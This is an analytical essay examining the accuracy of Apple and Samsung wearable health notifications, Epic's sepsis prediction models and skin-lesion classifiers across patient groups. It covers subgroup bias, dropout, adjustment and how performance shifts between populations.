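*Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (2025) seems to contradict Azarbarzin and colleagues. Its researchers reviewed 1,354 first-time sleep studies from Boston Medical Center, including 774 of Black patients and 455 of white patients. They reasoned that if oximeters missed falls in oxygen in dark skin, more Black patients would meet the 3% rule but fail the 4% rule. The share of patients who did so did not differ significantly between racial groups (p = 0.33), even after adjusting for age, weight and other illnesses.

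The comparison is a weak test of oximeter bias because both rules use the same oximeter. If the oximeter reads a true fall of 4 points as 3.5, the event fails the 4% rule but passes the 3% rule. If it reads a fall of 3 points as 2.6, the event fails both, unless the patient also wakes briefly. Bias can therefore lower both counts without greatly changing the number of people who meet only one rule. Azarbarzin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing oxygen-based scoring with airflow and heart rate.

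The Boston researchers also used an AHI cut-off of 5, while Apple's notification depends on a cut-off of 15. If scoring missed 20% of events, people with a true AHI between 5 and 6.25 would lose the diagnosis. People between 15 and 18.75 would drop out of the moderate group, and the Boston study did not look at them. Black patients in Boston also had the highest average AHI, which the researchers acknowledge may have masked a bias, because someone far above a cut-off stays above it even when scoring misses some events.

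The study shows that the choice between the two rules made no large difference by race in who received a diagnosis at that hospital. This is reassuring about the choice of rule but provides little evidence about the oximeter.

The researchers found that women had about half the odds of men of meeting the 4% rule, and they recommend abandoning it for that reason. Their data only partly support this recommendation. If the 4% rule were excluding women whom the 3% rule would include, more women than men should have met only the 3% rule, but there was no significant difference. Women in the study may have met the 4% rule less often because their apnea was milder.

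### A second test of Samsung's watch

The FDA cleared Apple's notification as substantially equivalent to Samsung's apnea feature, although the two work differently. Samsung's feature uses blood oxygen readings from the wrist and gives a result after two nights. Its sensitivity in the FDA summary was 82.7% and its specificity was 87.7%, so it finds more cases than Apple's but raises more false alarms. If 10% of users have moderate or severe apnea, about 43% of Samsung's positive results would be correct, compared with 83% of Apple's.

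In the laboratory study that Khayat and Floyd describe, the specificity of Samsung's feature was only 66.7%. The researchers had recruited people with diagnosed or likely apnea, so only 29 of the 147 volunteers had an AHI below 15 on both nights, or 50 counting the 21 whose nights disagreed. Even with 29 people, the 95% interval for specificity would run from about 48% to 81%, which doesn't overlap the 83.1% to 91.4% interval in the FDA summary. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The mix of volunteers is a more likely explanation, and it would mean that both figures are correct for the people tested.

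The test was not fully independent of the manufacturer. A matching trial registry entry, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Reliability of the Samsung Galaxy*, lists Stanford University as the lead sponsor and Samsung Electronics as a collaborator. Samsung has also announced a joint research project with Stanford based on the feature. Samsung's involvement makes an unfavourable specificity more credible, but it calls for more caution about the favourable results.

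In one of those favourable results, sensitivity stayed above 91% across skin tones and specificity was consistent. But the groups were small, and the watch and the reference test both measured oxygen with light, so they may share an error in darker skin. Apple's accelerometer avoids this shared sensor error, but its model can still learn some of it in training.

Missing data were a larger problem than in Apple's study. Because of weak signals, movement or poor contact with the wrist, 57 of the 147 people (39%) had no valid result on at least one laboratory night. If failures were independent, about 22% of nights failed. A feature that needs two good nights will therefore often require the wearer to try again. An advantage of Apple's slower design is that it needs only ten good nights out of 30, so failures at this rate would hardly affect it.

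The researchers also excluded people with significant heart disease, chronic lung disease, movement disorders or other sleep disorders. Khayat and Floyd point out that these conditions are common among patients referred for sleep testing. The study's results can't show how well the watch works for patients who have them.

Samsung is already replacing the software the researchers tested. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Samsung’s upgraded sleep apnea detection is rolling out to Galaxy Watch, and Galaxy Ring* that a new algorithm reached the company's latest watches and its ring in November 2026, with older watches to follow. The new algorithm grades severity instead of giving a yes-or-no result. The 66.7% specificity was measured on the old version, and the new one could do better or worse.

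Under the change control plan in the FDA summary, Apple may retrain the model, move the cut-off, shorten the 30-day period or change the number of nights required, as long as tests show that the new version is equivalent to the original. Each new test group must meet minimum numbers for age, sex, race, ethnicity and body mass index. The summary does not list skin tone among these requirements, although Apple set targets for it in the original study. If Apple keeps the same reference test, a retrained model could meet every requirement and still repeat any errors in that test.

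## The hypertension notification and its differences between groups

The hypertension notification was checked against a stronger reference test than the sleep apnea notification. Apple compared it with a month of readings from an arm cuff, which measures pressure directly and doesn't depend on light passing through skin. But the notification misses most people with hypertension, and its accuracy differs by age and body size. Apple's figures also imply that the study lost about a third of its volunteers with the darkest skin before the analysis.

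### From pulse signal to alert

Each heartbeat sends a wave of blood to the wrist, and the shape of the wave depends partly on blood pressure and on how stiff the arteries are. The watch's optical sensor records these waves for 60 seconds about every two hours while the wearer sits still (Apple, 2025). Software then turns the recordings into a decision in three steps.

1. A neural network, the feature extractor, converts each recording into a list of numbers that describe the signal. Apple trained it on recordings from the Apple Heart and Movement Study, a large volunteer study, without any blood pressure data. Training of this kind is called self-supervised, because the network practises on a task that needs no human labels. A typical task is to recognise that two altered copies of a recording come from the same original.
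2. Linear models multiply each number by a fitted weight and add up the results, which gives each recording a risk score. Apple fitted the weights using volunteers who had also measured their blood pressure with a cuff at home.
3. The software discards recordings made during sleep, averages the other scores over 30 days, and alerts the wearer if the average is above a threshold.

The first step lets Apple use the many recordings from people who never measured their blood pressure. But if few volunteers from a particular group supplied recordings, the network may represent that group's pulses poorly, and the linear models can't recover detail that the network has dropped.

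A month could supply up to about 240 waking recordings, but averaging them can't remove an error that repeats. For example, someone whose arteries have stiffened with age may get a high score every month, even with normal blood pressure.

Apple chose a threshold that favours specificity. In Apple's table, 64% of the people in the held-back set used to test the finished model had hypertension, compared with 33% in the training set. The FDA summary nevertheless states that the sets had matching distributions of disease severity. Apple's next, separate study is therefore the main evidence of accuracy.

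### The main study

Apple recruited two groups of adults with no diagnosis of hypertension, one without known risk factors and one with risk factors or past high readings. Participants measured their blood pressure twice each morning and twice each night for 30 days. Of the 2,229 people who enrolled, 2,135 completed the study, according to Apple's Japanese instructions for use (2025), and 1,863 supplied enough data for the main analysis.

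| Average home blood pressure (mmHg) | People analysed | Got an alert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (below 120/80) | 970 | 46 | Specificity 95.3% |
| Elevated (120–129, and below 80) | 308 | 53 | Specificity 82.8% |
| Stage 1 hypertension (130–134, or 80–84) | 304 | 90 | Sensitivity 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension (135 or more, or 85 or more) | 281 | 151 | Sensitivity 53.7% |

Overall, the watch alerted 241 of 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2% (95% interval 37.2% to 45.3%). Its specificity was 92.3% (90.6% to 93.7%). Both figures beat the goals Apple had set in advance, which were 30% and 90% according to the *Review Summary* (2026) from PMDA, Japan's medical device regulator. A sensitivity goal of 30% is very low. Apple had required at least 50% for the sleep apnea notification.

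The share of people alerted rises steadily with blood pressure, from 5% to 54%, so the score tracks the condition. The false alerts are also more useful than the specificity implies, because 53 of the 99 went to people with elevated blood pressure, who may benefit from advice. The other 46, or 14% of all 340 alerts, went to people with normal readings. But the watch missed nearly half of the stage 2 cases, which carry the greater long-term risk.

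Overall sensitivity depends on the mix of stages, which is an example of the spectrum effect. Stage 1 and stage 2 cases were about equally common in the study. If stage 1 were twice as common as stage 2, overall sensitivity would be about 38%.

The definition of hypertension makes a larger difference. Apple used an American guideline, which sets the threshold for home readings at 130/80. The Japanese guideline reproduced in Apple's instructions sets it at 135/85, which is also where Apple's stage 2 begins, so Apple's table can be recalculated using the Japanese definition.

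| | Limit of 130/80 | Limit of 135/85 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 241 of 585 (41.2%) | 151 of 281 (53.7%) |
| Specificity | 1,179 of 1,278 (92.3%) | 1,393 of 1,582 (88.1%) |
| Share of alerts that are right | 241 of 340 (71%) | 151 of 340 (44%) |

Both columns describe the same watch and the same volunteers. Under the Japanese definition, most people who receive an alert would not have hypertension, although many would have blood pressure close to the threshold.

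PMDA reports 243 alerts among 589 people with hypertension, which differs slightly from the FDA's counts. The 589 include 15 people whose watch collected too little data, and the regulator counts them as missed cases. Without them, sensitivity would be 42.3%.

The feature checks again every 30 days, so Apple also followed some people for six of these periods. After an adjustment to make the group resemble the main study, 86.4% of the 187 people without hypertension never got an alert (95% interval 80.2% to 92.5%). The figure would be about 62% if errors were independent from one period to the next. False alerts evidently go to the same people repeatedly, as one would expect from errors that averaging can't remove.

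This is reassuring about false alerts, but people whose hypertension is missed in one period may also be missed in later ones. The FDA summary doesn't give the sensitivity over six periods, which is probably higher than 41.2% but much lower than it would be if the results from each period were independent.

According to Apple's Japanese instructions, Apple has not validated the feature in people who have a pacemaker or an irregular rhythm such as atrial fibrillation, so there is no accuracy figure for them. The FDA clearance does not exclude people with either condition. Atrial fibrillation is common in people with hypertension and makes the pulse wave vary from beat to beat, so the feature could plausibly perform worse in people who have it.

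### Accuracy by age, body size and race

Apple reports differences between groups as ratios. A sensitivity ratio of 0.69 for people under 60 means the watch detects hypertension in them 0.69 times as often as in older people. The ratios are adjusted, which means a statistical model estimates the difference between people who are otherwise alike in age, sex, body mass index (BMI), race and blood pressure. Some ratios below are the inverse of those in the FDA summary, so that every row compares the named group with everyone else.

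| Group | Sensitivity ratio (95% interval) | Specificity ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.69 (0.55–0.85) | 1.09 (1.04–1.15) |
| BMI of 30 or below | 0.67 (0.55–0.81) | 1.06 (1.02–1.11) |
| Women | 0.93 (0.77–1.12) | 0.97 (0.93–1.03) |
| Not white | 0.87 (0.69–1.10) | 1.04 (1.01–1.07) |
| Black | 0.83 (0.65–1.08) | 1.03 (1.00–1.08) |
| Asian | 0.70 (0.43–1.16) | 1.00 (0.96–1.03) |
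| Hispanic | 1.41 (1.07–1.88) | 1.02 (0.97–1.06) |
| Fitzpatrick types V and VI | 0.90 (0.68–1.19) | 1.02 (0.98–1.08) |

The clearest differences are by age and BMI. Younger and leaner people get fewer alerts whether or not they have hypertension. The threshold is the same for everyone, so younger and leaner people must have lower scores at the same blood pressure. Apple suggests that older and heavier people may have more advanced disease or blood vessels at higher risk.

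Apple's age bands suggest that about 26% of the people analysed were 60 or older. If that share was the same among people with and without hypertension, the age ratios would give a sensitivity of about 53% and a specificity of about 87% in the older group, compared with about 37% and 94% in the younger group.

The specificity ratio of 1.09 means that about 13% of older people without hypertension get a false alert, compared with 6% of younger people. Ratios of specificity tend to make such gaps look small, because specificity is close to 100% in both groups. A ratio of false-alert rates would have been more informative.

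The FDA summary calls the differences by age and BMI clinically acceptable because older and heavier people are at higher risk. That is a fair reason to send them extra alerts, but a weaker reason to accept missed cases in other people. A lean 45-year-old with hypertension has a chance of an alert well below the advertised 41%.

Neither Apple's paper nor the FDA summary discusses the Hispanic result, although its interval excludes 1. The result may be a fluke, since chance alone would produce at least one this strong about 13% of the time in eight comparisons of this kind.

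### Should the figures be adjusted?

Apple and the FDA summary both state that after adjustment the feature's performance in Asian participants was "on par" with that in others. The table doesn't establish this. If sensitivity was 42% in non-Asian participants, a ratio of 0.70 would put it at about 30% in Asian participants, with an interval from 18% to 49%. That range includes equal performance, but also less than half the sensitivity. The interval's width suggests that it is based on about 40 Asian participants with hypertension, or fewer.

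Even if a larger study found an adjusted ratio of exactly 1, the notification could still miss Asian users with hypertension more often. The example below shows how, using two invented groups. The sensitivities roughly follow Apple's age and BMI ratios, and race has no effect of its own. The percentages in each group's column show how its members with hypertension are divided.

| Type of person | Sensitivity | Group A | Group B |
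|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or older, BMI above 30 | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| 60 or older, BMI 30 or below | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| Under 60, BMI above 30 | 41% | 25% | 20% |
| Under 60, BMI 30 or below | 28% | 25% | 60% |
| **Sensitivity in the whole group** | | **42%** | **34%** |

The adjusted ratio between groups A and B is 1, because people of the same age and BMI have the same chance of an alert. The unadjusted ratio is 0.8. Of every 100 people with hypertension, the watch misses 58 in group A and 66 in group B.

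Adjustment helps find the cause of a gap. If age and BMI explain it, engineers should work on how the model handles them, and Apple's change plan already permits adding demographic data to the model's inputs. Adjustment also corrects for differences that arose by chance in recruitment. The study's Asian participants were 43 years old on average, compared with 51 for the other participants, and had a lower average BMI (27.7 compared with 30.9). An unadjusted figure describes these volunteers, who may be younger than Asian wearers with undiagnosed hypertension in general.

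However, adjusting for age and weight can hide differences that users experience. If a group really is leaner than the rest of the population, lower sensitivity in that group means the product serves it less well, whatever the cause. Apple also adjusted for blood pressure. If one group's hypertension is mostly stage 1, its members will get fewer alerts, and an adjusted ratio won't show that difference either.

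The unadjusted rate isn't the right figure for every user either. A 65-year-old Asian man with a BMI of 32 knows his age and BMI as well as his race. If race has no effect of its own, his chance of an alert is the one in the first row of the example, not the average for his group. The unadjusted rate is more useful to a health service or regulator that wants to know how many cases the watch will miss in a population. Even then, they should weight the rate to that population's ages, body sizes and stages of hypertension, which may differ from the study's.

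Outside researchers could do this weighting if Apple published the number of alerts and cases in each subgroup. Apple plots the unadjusted ratios on a chart but doesn't print their values.

The question is especially important in Japan, where nearly all users are Asian. PMDA approved the feature in November 2025 based on the American study, which analysed about 203 Asian participants. In its review, PMDA repeats that there were no clinically significant differences by race after adjustment. A condition of the approval requires Apple to work with medical societies to help users and doctors understand the feature, but doesn't mention a new accuracy study in Japan.

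### Small groups and unequal dropout

Apple's figures for dark skin are imprecise as well. About 227 of the people analysed (12.2%) had Fitzpatrick skin types V or VI. If 31% of them had hypertension, as in the whole study, the sensitivity estimate for this group comes from about 70 cases. A sensitivity of 41% would have a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 53%. If the watch's true sensitivity were 10 points lower in this group than in everyone else, a study of this size would detect a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time.

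The volunteers missing from the analysis are a bigger concern. Apple gives each group's percentage of both the 2,229 people who enrolled and the 1,863 it analysed, so readers can estimate how many people were lost from each group.

| Group | Enrolled | Analysed | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick types V and VI | 337 | 227 | 32% |
| Everyone else | 1,892 | 1,636 | 14% |
| Black | 455 | 320 | 30% |
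| Everyone else | 1,774 | 1,543 | 13% |
| Asian | 227 | 203 | 11% |
| Aged 65 or older | 321 | 287 | 11% |
| BMI above 30 | 827 | 667 | 19% |

The table these estimates come from contains at least one error. It puts women at 43.1% of those enrolled and 54.5% of those analysed, which would mean about 961 women enrolled and 1,015 were analysed. Everyone analysed had enrolled, so one of the two percentages must be wrong, and other rows could contain mistakes too. The FDA summary confirms the two totals, the accuracy figures and the adjusted ratios, but it has no demographic table, so it can't confirm the dropout or correct the figures for women.

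If the skin-type figures are right, the reason for the loss matters. Apple says the people left out lacked enough watch data or cuff readings, or had seriously departed from the study's procedures, but it doesn't break these reasons down by group. The watch may have collected fewer usable recordings from volunteers with dark skin, because dark skin reflects less light. These volunteers may also have stopped taking cuff readings for reasons unrelated to the watch.

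The Japanese review lists 83 people who had a usable blood pressure result but too little watch data. Even if all 83 had dark skin, they would not account for the roughly 109 people lost from that group. Some must therefore have been lost for another reason or have lacked both kinds of data.

If the excluded volunteers stopped using the cuff, the watch's sensitivity in dark skin could still be about 41%. If the sensor failed on all of them, a similar share of wearers with dark skin would never get an alert, and sensitivity across that whole group would be about 28%. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two. Apple could narrow the range by publishing the reasons for exclusion broken down by skin type, which it must already have.

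### A projection for the United States

In February 2026, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published an estimate of what the alerts would mean across the American population. Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania, Adam Bress of the University of Utah and colleagues took the prevalence of undiagnosed hypertension from NHANES, a national health survey, and applied the sensitivity and specificity from Apple's study. Their 3,983 participants represented 127 million adults eligible for the feature, according to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*.

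In the whole eligible population, 69% of people who received an alert would have hypertension, and 79% of those who received no alert would not have it. The University of Utah reports the results for four groups.

| Group | Chance of hypertension | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 or older | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
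| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |

If a person over 60 gets no alert, their chance of having hypertension falls only from 45% to 34%. That is still more than twice the chance for a person under 30 before the watch has measured anything.

MedTech Dive reported that the feature's performance varied by age, race and ethnicity in this analysis. In fact only the prevalence varied. This can be checked with likelihood ratios, which show how much a result changes the odds of a condition:

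- Odds after an alert = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
- Odds after no alert = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

*Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives the two multipliers as 5.35 and 0.64. For people aged 60 or older, a 45% chance of hypertension equals odds of 0.82. Multiplying by 5.35 gives odds of 4.4, or an 81% chance, and multiplying by 0.64 gives odds of 0.52, or a 34% chance. The same multipliers reproduce the results for the other three groups to within rounding. The researchers therefore used one sensitivity and one specificity for everyone, although Apple had found that both differ by age.

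This illustration repeats the projection for each age group using the approximate rates calculated earlier, which were 37% sensitivity and 94% specificity for people under 60, and 53% sensitivity and 87% specificity for people aged 60 and over. The counts are per 1,000 people in each group.

| | Under 30, same accuracy for all | Under 30, accuracy by age | 60 or older, same accuracy for all | 60 or older, accuracy by age |
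|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with hypertension | 140 | 140 | 450 | 450 |
| Cases found | 58 | 52 | 185 | 241 |
| Cases missed | 82 | 88 | 265 | 209 |
| False alerts | 66 | 49 | 42 | 74 |
| Chance of hypertension after an alert | 47% | 51% | 81% | 76% |
| Chance of hypertension after no alert | 10% | 10% | 34% | 31% |

The probabilities change by no more than 5 percentage points, so the main conclusion still holds. The counts change more. Among older people, the watch would find 56 more cases per 1,000 than the projection implies, but also raise 32 more false alerts. These figures are rough because Apple's ratios are adjusted, whereas a projection needs unadjusted rates, and because people under 30 may differ from the rest of the under-60 group.

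For Hispanic adults, the change could be larger. Applying Apple's ratios of 1.41 and 1.02 in the same way raises the estimated chance of hypertension after an alert from 63% to about 74%, and lowers it after no alert from 17% to about 13%. But the 1.41 ratio is so uncertain that the original estimate may be more accurate.

The projection also combines two ways of measuring blood pressure. Apple measured accuracy against a month of home readings, while NHANES examiners take a few readings on one occasion. Many people have different blood pressure at an examination than at home. If some people counted as hypertensive in the survey have normal pressure at home, the true prevalence is lower than the figure used in the projection, and alerts would be right less often.

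According to The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert*, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on Apple's estimates, which "may not fully capture device performance". Their projection applies Apple's results to a representative population but adds no new evidence of the watch's accuracy in that population.

### Missed cases and false reassurance

Apple (2026) estimates that the feature will notify more than 1 million people with undiagnosed hypertension worldwide in its first year. At a sensitivity of 41%, about 1.4 million other users of the feature with hypertension would get no alert, although repeated monthly checks should reduce that number somewhat.

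Cohen thinks Apple has the wrong balance between finding cases and avoiding false alerts. She told Healthcare Brew (*Wearable hypertension alerts aren't meeting their promise, experts say*, 2026) that finding cases matters more for this condition, because a false alert leads at worst to a blood pressure check that the person should have anyway. Apple's own six-period results support her view to some extent, since false alerts build up much more slowly than they would if the errors were independent. Still, if a lower threshold made many alerts wrong, wearers might start to ignore them.

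An editorial quoted by The Independent called the feature "not suitable for large-scale, reliable hypertension screening". Apple presents it as a passive addition to normal care rather than as a screening test, and warns users during setup that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification. Even so, several of Cohen's patients have responded to a diagnosis by saying their watch hadn't alerted them.

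Whether the feature finds more hypertension depends on how people respond to getting an alert and to not getting one. Suppose 1,000 wearers have undiagnosed hypertension and half of them would soon have had a cuff check anyway. Of the other 500, about 206 get an alert. If half of those 206 then get a cuff check, the feature leads to 103 extra checks. But of the 500 who would have been checked anyway, about 294 get no alert. If 35% of those 294 feel reassured and skip the check, about 103 checks are lost, which cancels the gain.

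People may act on alerts much less often than that. If only 23.5% saw a doctor, as in the Omron Heart Study, the hypertension notification would lead to about 48 extra checks, and the benefit would disappear if only 16% of the 294 skipped theirs.

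## Hospital and skin-image models tested on new populations

The JAMA projection applied Apple's accuracy figures to a new population without measuring the watch's accuracy there. Researchers have measured how accurate some other medical machine-learning models are in new populations. Two well-studied examples are a hospital alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and classifiers that identify skin disease in photographs.

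Most of these studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The measure needs no cut-off and doesn't depend on how common the condition is, but the spectrum effect still applies to it.

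### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model is essentially a weighted sum of items in the patient's record. Epic fitted it to data from three health care organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of a popular sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The tool's AUROC was only 0.63. It raised an alert for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

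The drop came partly from the change of hospital and partly from a change in how sepsis was defined. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic counted every case billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals. Epic also treated the time a clinician intervened as the onset of sepsis, so the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis and could not learn from cases they missed. The Michigan team used a clinical definition instead, so the two AUROC figures differ in how cases were identified as well as in which patients were tested.

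A later Michigan study showed how much the model relied on care already under way. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated the model's accuracy on 77,582 hospital stays three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
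| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before doctors ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". Doctors learn little from an alert that depends on their own suspicion.

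The last row may put the model at a slight disadvantage, because it has less data early in a stay. Patients without sepsis may also have gone longer before treatment or discharge, giving them more chances to get a high score. Even so, the model did no better than chance in the patients for whom a warning would have been most useful.

Accuracy also varied widely between hospitals that ran the same model. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list nine hospitals with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at both hospitals with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or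 several illnesses. Sepsis is probably harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients, which would make this another example of the spectrum effect.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital system can retrain it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in four health systems that had each retrained it. To compare the sites, the researchers chose the cut-off at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

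| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

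A hospital can't simply copy another's cut-off. With Emory's cut-off of 37, the Michigan model would find fewer than 60% of cases.

The last row covers patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the model's scores for such patients. Counting them as missed cases lowers sensitivity from 60% to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory, although doctors had probably already begun treating many of them.

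The new model is better than the old one, but comparing these AUROCs with the 0.63 from 2021 exaggerates the improvement. In the same four health systems, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Wong and colleagues included people who visited the emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to recognise as free of sepsis, while the 2021 study covered only hospital stays.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy of the new model on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The model's AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases. For the same patients and scores, the overall AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis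 was used.

The new model seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. At Mass General Brigham, excluding scores produced after the first antibiotic order didn't lower the AUROC under Sepsis-3, the definition of sepsis used in training. Excluding scores produced after the first lactate test, another early sign that doctors suspect sepsis, lowered the AUROC to 0.75.

Warnings may still come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. At Emory, the new model's correct alerts came a median of only 1.9 hours before onset.

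Measured performance also depends heavily on whether a model is evaluated per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new model, which produces a score every 15 minutes, on 31,951 visits at three Boston-area hospitals without retraining it locally. Its AUROC was 0.86 based on each patient's highest score. When the researchers tested whether scores throughout the stay predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

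### Skin images and skin tone

Skin-image classifiers can have a stronger reference test, because a biopsy shows what a lesion is. A widely used test set, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), has 656 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, divided into three groups from light to dark skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled six studies that reported results by skin tone. The AUROC was 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI, so the classifiers ranked a pair of lesions in the wrong order 11% of the time in lighter skin and 18% in darker skin.

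The setting made at least as large a difference as skin tone. In the same meta-analysis, the AUROC was 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 with smartphone photographs. If more of the images of dark skin came from smartphones, the camera would explain part of the apparent skin-tone gap.

Differences in disease can have the same effect. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) found only a small effect of skin tone on DDI and asks whether the mix of diseases explains more of the drop in accuracy on new patients. In *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, three AI models made larger errors estimating burn size on dark skin, but those burns were also larger, covering a median of 6% of the body's surface compared with 2%. After adjusting for size, the researchers could no longer detect a difference, although 29 images of dark skin were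 too few to rule one out.

Grouping patients differently can reverse which group a model appears to do better on. *Use of convolutional neural networks in skin lesion analysis* reports an AUROC of 0.80 for images of light skin and 0.76 for medium and dark skin. When the researchers grouped the same model's results by race, it did better on non-white patients (0.90) than on white patients (0.78). Race is a poor substitute for skin tone, and the groups may also have had different diseases.

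Some of the difference is still probably real. Redness is an early sign of infection, burns and pressure injuries, but on the darkest skin this sign often looks purple, brown or grey (*CAMEO*, 2026). A classifier that has learned to detect red on light skin will miss it.

*Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Patel Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) tested a general-purpose model, since superseded, on 324 biopsy-confirmed images. The model's sensitivity and specificity for melanoma were both lower in skin types III to VI than in types I and II. In the English oximeter study, by contrast, sensitivity fell in darker skin while specificity rose, so a different cut-off for those patients could have offset much of the harm. When both fall, a different cut-off can reduce missed cases only by increasing false positives, or the reverse.

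### Retraining on diverse images

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* cites earlier evidence that further training on diverse images can close the performance gap between light and dark skin. But diverse training data doesn't guarantee an accurate classifier. The study's own classifier was trained on 31,219 diverse images and chose the right label out of nine for only 47% of 364 test images.

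Training on equal numbers of images may not make models equally accurate on lighter and darker skin. In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, Aggarwal (2021) trained one model on images of lighter skin and another on the same number of images of darker skin. The darker-skin model was worse at telling two skin cancers apart, according to the review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*. Each set had only 150 images, so the gap could be due to chance. Differences in image quality could also explain it.

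Two newer models have more encouraging results. *DermINO* (2025) reports stable accuracy across all six Fitzpatrick types and attributes this to varied training data and the training method. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that its model reversed the usual gap on a large public image set. On the same set, two competing models did worst on type VI skin, scoring 28.1% and 9.8%. All the models scored low on DDI, however, so the reversal doesn't mean any of them is ready for use on dark skin.

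A simpler method leaves the model unchanged and sets a separate cut-off for each skin type. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) found that this improved outlining of psoriasis on the darkest skin. The method requires the patient's skin type as an input, and it helps only when the model's scores are informative but the cut-off is wrong.

### Cues that stop working

When an oximeter reads too high on dark skin, investigators can use physics to decide where to look for the problem. But a learned model can use anything in its training data that correlates with the outcome, including the habits of the people who collected the data.

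Suppose a sepsis model has learned to flag every patient with an early order for a blood culture. At the hospital that supplied the training data, doctors order one early for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others, so the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At another hospital, doctors order an early culture for only 30% of patients with sepsis. With the same software and the same disease, the model's sensitivity there is 30%.

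A model may fail for a group of patients that no subgroup analysis covers. Epic's first model failed for patients whose doctors did not yet suspect sepsis. Results by age, sex and race could have looked fine despite this failure, because hospitals don't record "not yet suspected" as a patient characteristic. The Michigan team found the failure by examining what information was available to the model at each moment.

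Models can also use personal characteristics as cues. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) describe an Apple model trained on activity, heart rate and other watch data from about 162,000 people. They suspect that it encodes demographic characteristics and uses them to predict heart failure. Because heart failure is more common in older people, a model that relies mostly on age will look accurate across a wide range of ages but do worse among people of similar age. Among participants aged 33 or younger, this model's AUROC for heart failure was 0.62, against 0.75 for another Apple model that uses the pulse signal. Only about 29 people in that age group had heart failure, so both figures are uncertain.

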